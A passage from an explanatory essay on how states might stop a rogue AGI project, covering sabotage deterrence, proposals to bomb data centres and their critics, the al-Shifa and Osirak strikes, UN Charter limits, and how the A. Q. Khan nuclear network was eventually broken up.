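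Sabotage could still stop a builder who wasn't deterred by the threat of it. Attacking a private project carries less risk of war than attacking a superpower's, because a private builder can't retaliate against a great power. But the attacker would have to find the project before training ends. After that, the builder can copy the weights elsewhere, and disabling the original site no longer removes the model. MAIM relies on rivals being able to see each other's large projects, and a patient builder with 2,000 chips might go unnoticed.

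### Attacks on data centres

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that countries enforcing a worldwide halt should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Three years later, the idea appeared in *Superpowers and AGI*, a September report on rivalry with China from CNAS, a mainstream think tank. Wilkins (2026) describes the report in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who once worked on national security in the Obama administration, considers what the United States could do if China were about to reach AGI first, and urges it to prepare for options up to military strikes. Stokes notes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but also discusses sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, and suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

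Wilkins openly ridicules the idea. More detailed criticism followed the publication of MAIM in 2025. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, warned that threats of preventive attack could make a crisis between nuclear powers more dangerous. China might regard a strike on its data centres as the start of a war, even if Washington said its aims were limited. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that governments can't reliably observe how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they might miss a real project or attack a harmless one.

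The United States may already have made a mistake of this kind in August 1998, when its cruise missiles destroyed the privately owned al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. Officials said a soil sample contained a chemical used to make nerve gas, and they linked the plant to Osama bin Laden. The plant was one of Sudan's main suppliers of medicines, and outside investigators found no convincing evidence that it had made anything else. The next year, the American government released the owner's frozen assets rather than defend the freeze in court. AI chips are even more ambiguous evidence than a chemical trace, because they look the same whatever they are computing.

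Even an accurate strike can backfire. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear weapons capability without a firm plan, and that the bombing prompted a determined secret programme. A government whose AI site is bombed could respond by spreading its remaining chips over many smaller sites.

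The UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A training run is not an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how imminent a danger must be before a state may act first. A strike would be easiest to justify if there were strong evidence of a catastrophic and imminent danger, the host state had refused every peaceful offer, and nobody had yet copied the model. Governments would rarely be sure of all three.

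### The A. Q. Khan network

The longest-running example of a state protecting a private supplier comes from nuclear weapons. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took designs and supplier lists home to Pakistan in 1975 and became a national hero for his part in its bomb programme. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the Netherlands had been ready to arrest Khan but let him go because the CIA wanted to watch him.

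Khan's associates agreed to supply Iran with centrifuge technology in 1987, and the network later supplied North Korea and Libya. It had businesspeople and workshops in Malaysia, Dubai, Switzerland and elsewhere. Many of the parts had ordinary industrial uses, so an individual order did not necessarily look suspicious. How much Pakistan's leaders knew remains disputed, but Khan's position at home gave him protection that an ordinary smuggler would have lacked.

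By about 2000, American and British intelligence agencies were getting detailed information about the network, partly from people inside it. They kept watching to identify more of its members and customers. In October 2003, they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya, which was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, gave up its weapons programmes two months later and handed over documents that exposed the network further.

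Faced with this evidence, Pakistan dismissed Khan as a government adviser in January 2004. He confessed on television in February, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan confined him to his house for five years but never let foreign investigators question him directly.

More than 16 years passed between the deal with Iran and Khan's confession. Informants, an intercepted shipment and a customer's change of mind eventually broke up the network without a military attack, which is encouraging for intelligence and diplomacy. But Iran and North Korea kept what they had bought. The agencies also had time to watch for three years because centrifuges take a long time to build and run. If they watched an AI project for that long, the builder could complete ten 100-day training runs.

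Stopping the shipments did not recover the knowledge either. Swiss investigators later found plans for nuclear weapons on computers belonging to a family that had worked for Khan. The Swiss government destroyed the files, but nobody could find out how many other copies existed.
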